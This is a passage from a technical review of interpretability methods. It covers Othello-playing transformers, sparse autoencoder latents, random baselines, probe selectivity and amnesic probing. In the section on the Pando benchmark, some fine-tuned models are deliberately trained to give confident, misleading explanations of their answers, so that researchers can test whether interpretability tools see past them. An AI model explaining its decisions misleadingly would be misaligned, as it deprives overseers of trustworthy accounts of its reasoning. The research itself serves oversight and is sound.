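On the 48 outer squares, the most severe drop was ten times as common in the target positions as in the control positions. The researchers left out the 12 squares next to the centre after seeing weak results there, so the fourfold difference on all 60 squares is the safer estimate. Either way, the effect is specific to the pattern but incomplete. Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of the target positions, so other neurons or attention heads must also support the move.

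### Rules for learned latents

Zhang's master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), applied the same idea to latents. It used a smaller model, with six layers, that played on a 6 × 6 board. For each layer, Zhang trained an SAE on the residual stream and a transcoder on the MLP. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the MLP's output from its input, so its latents represent steps of a computation instead of the contents of one activation. The model's legal-move accuracy was 99.62%, and inserting any of these networks lowered it by at most 0.33 percentage points.

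Zhang then fitted trees that use about 700 yes-or-no facts to predict whether a latent fires, choosing the shallowest tree of depth ten or less that reached an F1 of 0.99.

| Layer | Transcoder latents tested | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 | SAE latents with F1 above 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% |
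| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% |

Zhang concludes that early layers hold simple facts and later layers hold complex combinations. The share of transcoder latents described almost perfectly falls from 58.1% to 1.8%, but this decline depends on the measure. The number of such latents falls only from 150 to 53, while the number tested grows elevenfold. With a limit of 0.90, the share rises again in the last layers, although Zhang notes that most of the layer 5 trees that meet this limit are too deep and complicated for a person to understand.

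High F1 scores also overstate how well the trees describe rare latents, because Zhang collected equal numbers of positions where a latent fired and where it didn't. A rule with 99% precision and recall on this balanced data has 50% precision in real games if the latent fires in 1% of positions.

A latent's label can be ambiguous even when the rules are known. One latent in layer 0 had a perfect F1 for "position 8 has not been played", and Zhang describes it as tracking the sequence of moves. Because discs never leave the board, "square 8 is empty" is equivalent in every Othello game, so the label depends on which facts the researcher put in the list.

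To check whether using single trees was limiting the scores, Zhang also fitted random forests. In both the transcoders and the SAEs, about 70% of latents had an F1 above 0.9 with both a single tree and a forest. For 13% of transcoder latents and 20% of SAE latents, neither reached 0.9. Zhang attributes these failures to facts missing from the list of 700. That is plausible, but forests also split on one fact at a time, so they could miss the same kinds of pattern as a single tree.

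Six interventions tested whether the model uses these latents. In one, Zhang swapped the values of the latents for "the last move was 32" and "the last move was 18". The probability of moves legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%, and the probability of moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. All six interventions used hand-picked latents in a single game, so they can't be used to estimate how many latents work this way.

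Zhang attributes the latents' higher scores to the way they separate features that single neurons mix together. Comparing the results with those of Singh and colleagues can't settle whether this is right, because the two studies differ in board, tree depth, list of facts and score. The studies do agree about the last layer, which simple rules did not explain well in either model. In Zhang's model this is layer 5, which had the smallest share of rule-like latents. Singh and colleagues left out OthelloGPT's last layer for this reason. Layer 5 of OthelloGPT held many of the rule-like neurons, but it is the sixth of eight layers.

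### Is the model a bag of heuristics?

Researchers who analyzed OthelloGPT in 2024 concluded that it probably has no compact algorithm for the game. They proposed that it adds up a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each concern a small part of the board and are usually but not always right. For example, one neuron in layer 1 follows the rule that if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are probably "yours". The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is still "mine" after the move, and later layers then correct the error. The rule applies only to these squares, so the same pattern one row down needs a different neuron.

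More systematic evidence also supports this view. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal. In layers 4 to 6, neurons that are each associated with a single move detected 75% of these patterns with an F1 above 0.99. The architecture is another reason to expect shortcuts. A person updates the board after every move, up to 60 times in a row, but OthelloGPT has only eight layers for these updates. It also can't start from the finished board of the previous move, because that board is complete only in later layers.

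An experiment in 2025 produced evidence against part of this view. It tested rules for flipping discs, each defined by a direction, the number of discs to flip and the position of the disc that closes the line. A neuron counted as following a rule if its average activation was more than 0.17 higher when the rule applied. For each move, the experimenter left the neurons whose rules applied unchanged, fixed all others at their averages, and used probes to see which discs flipped. If the unchanged neurons computed the flips, the results should have matched those of the intact model. In most layers, they were no better than with every neuron fixed at its average. They improved only in later layers, where many neurons were left unchanged.

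The same project found attention heads that copy each disc's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. A simplified version of this copying reproduced 82% of the colours that probes read from the attention layers' output. The copying is closer to a weighted average than to a list of rules, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their trees do not cover such mechanisms.

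The failed flipping experiment is limited evidence because it tested only one family of exact rules and the experimenter did not exclude a programming error. A bag of approximate rules could also fail the test, because the corrections might come from neurons that the experiment switched off for matching no exact rule. The evidence for rule-like neurons is strongest for deciding which moves are legal, in layers 5 and 6, and much weaker for the earlier step of working out the board state.

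A model may also rely less on the board state than a probe's accuracy suggests. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) studied how models extrapolate from a small amount of new information. For Othello, it found a bias towards the set of legal next moves, so a model would tend to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

### Language models with planted rules

Researchers know the rules of Othello, but they must still discover the rules OthelloGPT learned for playing it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) chose the decision rules themselves. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a general language model, Gemma-2-2B-instruct, each to answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. The inputs had ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each tree had a depth $d$ from one to four and used $d$ of these fields. Every model they kept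 followed its tree on more than 95% of validation inputs.

The benchmark also controls what a model says about its rule. The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their answers faithfully, a third to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant fields, and a third to give none. This matters because an interpretability tool can look useful even if one could have learned as much by asking the model. Zhong and colleagues make the point with a bound. Let $D$ be the observed answers, $V$ the explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Then the best achievable accuracy with the tool exceeds the best achievable accuracy without it by at most

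$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)} ,$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ adds about $Y$ once everything else is known. If the explanation already gives away the whole rule, $I$ is zero and no tool can help.

In each test, GPT-5.1 received ten of a model's inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. The tools worked as follows.

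- Gradient attribution measures how strongly the model's preference for "yes" over "no" reacts to small changes in each field. RelP, short for relevance patching, is a refined version.
- The logit lens applies the model's output step to activations from earlier layers to see which words they favour.
- The SAE method lists the latents with the most influence on the answer, with machine-written descriptions.
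- Circuit tracing follows contributions from one transcoder latent to the next.

| Extra information | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
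| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The figures are average accuracies, give or take about two points. When the model explained itself honestly, that explanation was the best source. Without one, the gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points, and the logit lens, SAE latents and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement.

Even the gain from gradients is modest. One comparison method used neither the model's internals nor a language model. It searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and combined their predictions by vote. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, about the same as the plain gradient. Knowing in advance that the rule was a tree therefore helped about as much as having access to the model's internals.

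Accuracy may understate how much the gradients reveal. A full tree of depth four has 16 leaves, and ten examples reach at most ten of them, so the examples don't determine the whole rule even when the right fields are known. At this depth every method scored between 57% and 61%, hardly better than always giving the more common answer. Zhong and colleagues therefore also computed an F1 score for whether the written rules named the right fields. For models trained without explanations, RelP raised this score from 62% to 78%, while SAE latents reached only 63%.

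### What the tools picked up

To explain the failures, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into a score for every field and asked what made the scores vary. They used 80 models for car purchases and five fields with two possible values each. The analysis first measures the share of variance that depends on which field it is, then the extra share explained by the field's value, and finally the extra share explained by whether the hidden rule uses the field:

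$$\Delta R^2_{\text{rule}} = R^2_{\text{field, value, rule}} - R^2_{\text{field, value}} .$$

If a tool gives "colour" a high score in every model, including those that ignore colour, the first share is large and the last is near zero. A useful tool has a small first share and a large last share.

| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
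| Plain gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE latents, TF-IDF weights | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE latents, raw activations | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE latents, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The scores from the logit lens and one SAE method depended mostly on which field was being scored. Zhong and colleagues describe this as representing the task instead of the decision. That description fits the other two SAE methods less well, because the three causes together left most of their variance unexplained. The field's value had little effect on any tool's scores. In a related test on all ten fields, the gradient methods separated relevant fields from irrelevant ones with an AUC above 0.79, while the SAE scores were at chance.

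Reading a rule off a list of active latents can therefore mislead. The model has to process "colour: red" whether or not colour affects its answer, so a latent for colour can fire strongly in both cases. A threshold test on that latent would detect the colour accurately but would not show whether colour affected the decision. But Pando did not fit threshold tests or other probes to latents, so it does not measure how well a probe with many labelled examples would do.

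### How far these models stand in for general ones

OthelloGPT is unusual in ways that probably make rule-like neurons easier to find. A model of the same size can learn chess, which is far more complex, so OthelloGPT has room to give many patterns their own neurons and less need for superposition. A few hundred facts describe an Othello position completely, but no such list exists for ordinary text. The random training games matter too. As Cao and colleagues recount, an earlier study found that a version of the model trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of that model's moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid.

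Pando starts from a general language model, but its rules are short, artificial and based on named fields. Zhong and colleagues argue that this makes the failures informative, because tools that struggle in such an easy setting are unlikely to succeed in harder ones. The argument is fair for gradients and for reading activations in general, but it is weaker for SAEs. The latents came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that predates the fine-tuning, so nothing in their training encouraged a latent for the new rule. A rule that a model learned during its original training might be easier to find among them.

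Some researchers have begun to look for rules directly in general models. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) presents MechaRule, a method that tries to tie rules for a language model's behaviour to particular neurons. Because the model's true rules aren't known, the evidence for a proposed rule has to come from how well it predicts new behaviour and from what changes when someone intervenes on its neurons.

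## Random baselines and the risk of chance findings

Even when nobody knows a model's true rules, a researcher can measure how well a probe scores when there is nothing to find. This baseline shows how much of a good score could arise without a real finding. To create it, the researcher breaks the link between the labels and the texts, uses an untrained model, or uses an untrained SAE.

### What luck can achieve

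Take 100 texts, half of them French, and 10,000 latents unrelated to French, each of which passes its cut-off on a random half of the texts. Each threshold test is right 50% of the time on average. On $n$ texts, its accuracy has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 5 percentage points here. The best of 10,000 independent values from a bell curve typically lies about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the best test has an accuracy of about

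$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3.85}{2\sqrt{n}} .$$

That is 69% with 100 texts and 56% with 1,000. Also trying every cut-off and both directions raises these figures to about 72% and 57%.

The number of texts affects the best score expected by chance much more than the number of latents does. With 100 texts, going from 10,000 latents to a million raises that score only from 69% to 74%. The score is lower for latents that fire rarely. If each fires on 5% of the texts, the best one reaches only about 59%, because it gives the same answer for nearly every text. Trees are more prone to chance findings, because each further split repeats the search within a smaller group. In a balanced group of 50 texts, the best of 10,000 fixed cut-offs reaches about 77%.

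Real latents are correlated with one another, so testing them gives fewer independent chances of a lucky score than there are latents. A permutation test accounts for this correlation. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole search, including any preselection of latents, and records the best score. Doing this many times gives the range of best scores that chance alone produces on these activations.

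Held-out texts remove the error more directly. A latent chosen by luck falls to about 50% accuracy on them, as long as nobody used those texts to choose the latent. Neither method detects a confound, so if the French texts are mostly recipes, a latent that responds to food will pass both checks.

### Limiting false discoveries

Researchers often want a list of all the latents related to a label. Testing 10,000 unrelated latents at the usual 5% level yields about 500 false findings. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 texts and fixed cut-offs, a latent then needs an accuracy of about 73% to pass, instead of 59%, so the test misses many real but weak relationships.

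A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this for SAE latents with a statistical method called knockoffs.

1. For each latent, generate an artificial copy, its knockoff. The knockoffs imitate the correlations among the original latents, but the procedure that makes them doesn't use the labels.
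2. Fit one linear probe to all the latents and knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. Give each latent $j$ the score $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is its weight and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its knockoff's weight.
4. Select the latents with $W_j \ge t$, where $t$ is the smallest cut-off for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q .$$

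Here $q$ is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. If a latent adds no information about the label beyond what the other latents provide, its knockoff is as likely as the latent to get the larger weight. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many large positive scores are due to chance.

Enkhbayar applied the method to film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, using the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in an SAE for the smallest Pythia model. With $q$ at 10%, the cut-off was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. By the formula, at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower, so there were far more large positive scores than chance would produce.

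Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the latents are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow, because a latent can also fail when the evidence is too weak or when it duplicates another latent. In the earlier cooking example, A′ fires on nearly the same texts as A, so it might fail despite being an excellent detector by itself. Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the most negative scores as misleading, but the method treats such scores as a normal result of chance.

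The 10% limit also holds only on average over repeated studies, and only if the knockoffs correctly imitate the latents' distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which poorly describes latents that are often exactly zero. The result is still useful as a list of candidates, but it concerns only association with the label, so the model may not use any of the 129 latents.

### Random labels and selectivity

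A flexible probe creates a different risk, because it can learn arbitrary labels and still succeed on new texts that contain the same words. Hewitt and Liang measured this with their control tasks, in which each word has a fixed random tag. They define a probe's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}.$$

For parts of speech, selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the neural network. Reducing the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

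They also tested probes that link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The control version randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: link to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A neural network correctly predicted 92.3% of the real links and 93.0% of the control links, so its selectivity was −0.7.

Selectivity and accuracy can rank layers differently. Linear probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which may explain its higher accuracy.

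A threshold test can memorise very little, so its control score should be low, though not necessarily at chance. If the word "the" happens to get the label "yes", a latent that fires on "the" will predict some of the control labels, even on new texts.

A control task can also target a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that use activations from a model's written reasoning to predict whether copying an activation into another run of the model will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for early positions than for late ones, so one control shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. A probe that had learned only position would do equally well on the shuffled labels. All 50 probes had higher AUCs on the real labels, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

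A control task detects only the shortcut it imitates, so Barez and colleagues claim too much when they write that high selectivity shows that the activations genuinely encode the property. The food latent, for example, would have high selectivity as a detector of French, because random labels for words are unrelated to recipes.

### Should a probe be weak or strong?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. For them, the aim of probing is to measure the information that activations $R$ hold about a label $T$. A probe $q$ gives a lower bound,

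$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average error, also in bits. The better the probe, the closer the bound, so one should always use the best probe available. In the cooking example, the test on latent A removed 0.44 of 0.72 bits of uncertainty. If that holds on new texts, the activations hold at least 0.44 bits about cooking, and a stronger probe might find more.

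They also object to the control tasks themselves. Each word gets a single tag, although "love" can be a noun or a verb, and the best possible solution is pure memorisation. Memorising words is part of knowing a language, so they see no reason to penalise a probe for it.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by this argument, a perfect probe would measure a fact about language and nothing about the model. If every sentence produces different activations, those activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. So they compare the activations with a simpler version that keeps only each word's identity. For parts of speech, multilingual BERT's activations gave more information than fixed word vectors in only 5 of 11 languages. For grammatical relations they gave more in all 11, but the gain was at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

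In some languages the estimated gain was negative, which is impossible for the true information because removing a word's context can't add any. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. Some information was harder to extract from BERT than from plain word vectors, and they call for a better definition of ease of extraction. Threshold tests are meant to measure that ease. A text already contains the information about its own topic, and the test checks whether the model has put that information on one axis.

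Later work narrowed the disagreement but did not settle it. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent ways to control a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) supports part of the criticism. Its prompting-based probe reached 74% on random part-of-speech tags, which made it look the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone, since activations contain word identity and a probe can use it to recover any tag tied to a word.

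### Counting the cost of a rule

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction in bits. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message because Alice mainly has to correct its errors. Bob also needs the probe, so the total includes both its errors and its complexity.

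In their online version, Alice doesn't send the probe's weights. She sends a small block of labels directly, and both train the same probe on it. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block, then both retrain on everything sent so far. With $K$ possible labels and blocks $B_1$ to $B_S$, the first of which holds $n_1$ labels, the total length is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{m=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in B_m} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{m-1}(y_j \mid x_j)} ,$$

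where $q_{m-1}(y_j \mid x_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $m-1$ blocks gives to the correct label $y_j$ for activation $x_j$. A simple pattern keeps the message short because the probe learns it from the first few blocks.

The table shows results for a neural probe on ELMo, with real part-of-speech tags and with control tags.

| ELMo activations | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Length, real | Length, control |
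| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits. The bit counts were also more stable across ten sizes of probe. The real tags took fewer bits at every size, while accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags at eight of the ten. The approach is still in use, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

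The same accounting works for threshold tests. Without a probe, sending 100 balanced yes-or-no labels takes 100 bits. Telling Bob which of 10,000 latents to use takes $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits. If that latent has the lucky accuracy of 69%, correcting its errors takes another 89.3 bits, so the total is 102.6 bits, more than sending the labels directly. A latent with 90% accuracy needs only 46.9 bits of corrections, for a total of about 60. Each further latent in a tree adds 13.3 bits, so it has to reduce the corrections by more than that to shorten the message. A confounded latent can still pass this check because it does shorten the message.

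### Networks that have learned nothing

The controls so far keep the trained model and change the labels. Voita and Titov also ran a control that keeps the real labels and ELMo's trained word vectors but replaces the layers above them with random matrices.

| Activations | Parts of speech: accuracy | Length | Phrase types: accuracy | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word vectors only | 91.3% | 462 kilobits | 75.9% | 1,149 kilobits |
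| First random layer | 95.7% | 294 kilobits | 77.6% | 1,081 kilobits |
| First trained layer | 97.8% | 192 kilobits | 86.4% | 570 kilobits |

The random layer improved on the word vectors because it mixes in information from neighbouring words, which is often enough to tell a noun from a verb. A probe's score of 95.7% for parts of speech is therefore not evidence that the model learned any grammar beyond what the word vectors contain. Training made a much larger difference for phrase types, such as noun phrases, so they are a far better test of what a model has learned.

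SAEs can make a random network look even more meaningful. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each latent from example texts, then used the description to judge whether the marked tokens in other examples activated that latent. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for these judgments were similar for the trained and random networks.

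Heap and colleagues found a likely reason in another comparison, where they kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. The scores fell to near chance, so consistent input vectors mattered more for these scores than trained weights did. If "simmer" always enters a network as the same vector, an SAE can find traces of it even in the outputs of random layers.

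A small calculation shows how this structure survives. Suppose an input is a sum of a few directions, written $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A random matrix $W$ turns it into

$$Wx = (WD)\,z .$$

The directions change but $z$ stays the same, so the result is still a sum of a few directions in the same amounts. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, these seemed to preserve the structure or even add to it, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

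Latents in random networks fired mostly on one token or a few, while later layers of trained networks had latents that fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The scores did not capture this difference. A threshold on a "simmer" latent from a random network would detect some cooking texts, including new ones, but would be less likely to detect a passage about cooking that contains none of the usual words.

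The resemblance between trained and random networks was weaker in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also cite a chess experiment in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained model than from a random one. They suggest this is because a concept in language tends to appear only rarely, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

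### SAEs with frozen random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) uses a trained language model but randomises parts of the SAE. In one version, the decoder's directions stay at random values while the encoder learns. In a softer version, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. In the third, the encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

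In the headline comparison, frozen SAEs score 0.69 on single-latent probing and 0.87 on interpretability, while fully trained SAEs score 0.72 and 0.90. The frozen scores on different measures come from different versions of the frozen SAE. The table shows each version separately for one SAE design with 73,728 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The last column reports whether swapping latent values changes one fact in the model's output without disturbing others.

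| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on 1 latent | Probe on 5 latents | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No frozen version matches the trained SAE on every measure. The random encoder is the most relevant baseline for threshold tests, because a latent's value comes from the encoder. An SAE with a random decoder still has a trained encoder, so its score of 0.69 is weak evidence about random tests. The random encoder keeps a bit over 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.50. But its latents were much harder to describe. Only about 30% had interpretability scores above 0.7, whereas the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

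The softer version is less random than it sounds, because a similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can therefore reach a similarity of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ to it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 to any latent's starting direction, but this doesn't exclude partial matches. In Chanin's tests on artificial data, SAEs with average matches of 0.56 to 0.79 already supported nearly perfect probes. However, raising the required similarity to 0.95, which limits the match from a perpendicular start to about 0.31, lowered the single-latent score only from 0.66 to 0.64.

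The word "match" in the paper's conclusion also needs care. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing, even with only three training runs each. In Chanin's repeated runs of SAEBench's older test, which seems to be the one used here, the smallest reliable difference between two single runs was 0.035. Noise that large can easily hide a gap of 0.03, so failing to find a difference is poor evidence that two SAEs are equally good. The gap between the trained SAE and the random encoder at layer 19 was larger, at 0.08.

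### Why random directions can give readable splits

A score of 0.64 from random directions is still well above guessing, and it comes from held-out texts, so luck in the sample doesn't explain it. Suppose the activations for two classes form round clouds in a space of 2,304 dimensions, with centres 10 standard deviations apart. A linear probe along the line between the centres makes almost no errors. A threshold test along another direction, with cosine $c$ to that line, has an accuracy of

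$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{10\,c}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean. A typical random direction has a cosine of about 0.02 in size, which gives 54%. The best of 73,728 has a cosine of about 0.09, which gives 67%.

This test keeps its 67% on new texts because the classes differ along that direction. Testing on held-out data rules out chance patterns in the sample, but it doesn't show that SAE training found the direction. Random directions do even better if both the activations and the difference between the classes lie mostly in fewer dimensions.

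One possible defence of SAEs is that they represent concepts through groups of latents, which would make tests on single latents unfair. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and change latents one at a time, and that the best frozen version was only 3% to 8% behind even with five latents. The gap is larger when measured by error rate. At layer 19, the trained SAE's five-latent probes were wrong 10% of the time, compared with 17% for the random decoder's. Five latents out of tens of thousands are also a limited test of what larger groups can represent.

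Their experiment on artificial data tests more directly whether SAEs find the right directions. They generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them present at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones, while the fourth, Top-k, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, Top-k recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

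Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. The percentages depend on the setting, which packs 32 features into each dimension. On SynthSAEBench, the average match between true directions and a Top-k SAE's latents rose from 0.64 to 0.83 when the SAE could use 100 latents at a time instead of 20. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap between the two on each measure.

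### Testing against explicit alternatives

Méloux and colleagues generalise this advice. They demonstrate the problem on a BERT model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with sentiment at the 5% level, and a simple probe did better than guessing. The correlations disappear after correcting for the number tested. But some effects are too large to be due to chance and still no larger than in a random network, and no such correction removes them. A claim about what a model has learned therefore needs a comparison with a specific alternative.

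Several alternatives suit threshold tests and shallow trees.

| Alternative | What it keeps | What a clearly better real score rules out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the whole search | Luck in the search |
| Random weights | The texts and the architecture | Structure already present in the input |
| Randomly rotated activations | All the information, on different axes | The idea that any axes would do as well |
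| An early checkpoint | The architecture and some training | The idea that early training is enough |
| A random SAE encoder | The trained model and the number of latents | The idea that many random directions are enough |

The rotation is especially useful for threshold tests because, unlike a full linear probe, they can't adjust weights to undo it. Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of check when they compared neurons with random mixtures of neurons.

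To turn a comparison into a test, the researcher draws $B$ random versions of the alternative, runs the same analysis on each, and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random versions that score at least as well}}{B + 1} .$$

With 20 randomized versions, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/21, just below 0.05. Méloux and colleagues note that many of these checks take little compute, since shuffling labels or rotating activations requires no retraining. Comparing SAE latents against random-weight networks takes more compute, because each random network needs its own SAE. When Méloux and colleagues applied such a test to probing, it eliminated some false findings and substantially reduced the size of others.

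Failing to beat a random baseline doesn't prove that a model lacks a property. A trained model may well represent parts of speech, even though a probe does nearly as well on a random layer. Beating a baseline rules out only one alternative explanation. For example, a latent that responds to food in general can beat both shuffled labels and random weights as a detector of French recipes. Two descriptions of the same unit can also both pass. In Zhang's Othello model, no baseline could distinguish "position 8 has not been played" from "square 8 is empty", because the two agree in every game.

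If a threshold test beats all the alternatives in the table on texts without the confound, that would establish that training has made the property readable on that axis. The model might still make little use of that axis, as with Quirke and colleagues' German neuron early in training.

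## Interventions that test whether the model uses what a probe finds

A simple model could have an internal state of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and answer "yes" when $a$ is positive and "no" otherwise. Suppose $b$ has the same sign as $a$ on 95% of inputs but never affects the answer. The threshold test $b > 0$ then predicts the model's answer on 95% of inputs, including new ones, but setting $b$ to zero on every input changes none of the model's answers. The answer is decodable from $b$, because a probe can recover it, but the model doesn't use $b$.

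Deleting a number can also hide the fact that the model uses it. Suppose the model holds two identical copies, $a_1 = a_2$, and answers according to the sign of $a_1 + a_2$. Setting $a_1$ to zero changes no answers, because $a_2$ still gives the sum the same sign, and the same is true of deleting only $a_2$. A researcher who deletes one number at a time would conclude that the model uses neither, although it cannot answer once both are deleted. Replacing a number with its value from another input can reveal that the model uses it. If both copies are 1 and the researcher replaces $a_1$ with −3, the sum becomes −2 and the answer changes. Redundancy may also explain why many moves in OthelloGPT kept much of their probability after researchers zeroed the neurons for the pattern that made those moves legal.

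### Removing a property from BERT

Barez and colleagues trace the idea of changing a model's behaviour through a probe back to work from 2018. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether a model needs what a probe finds. They removed a property from BERT's activations and measured how well the model could still predict words.

To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it and deleted the direction the probe had used. For a probe with weights $w$, this turns an activation $h$ into

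$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

After one probe's direction is deleted, the property may still be readable along other directions. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on the remaining representation, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. For a property with many labels, each round deleted one direction per label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

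The table shows the results for BERT's last layer when the word to predict was visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT got about 94% of these words right.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
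| Part of speech, 45 types | 13.2% | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
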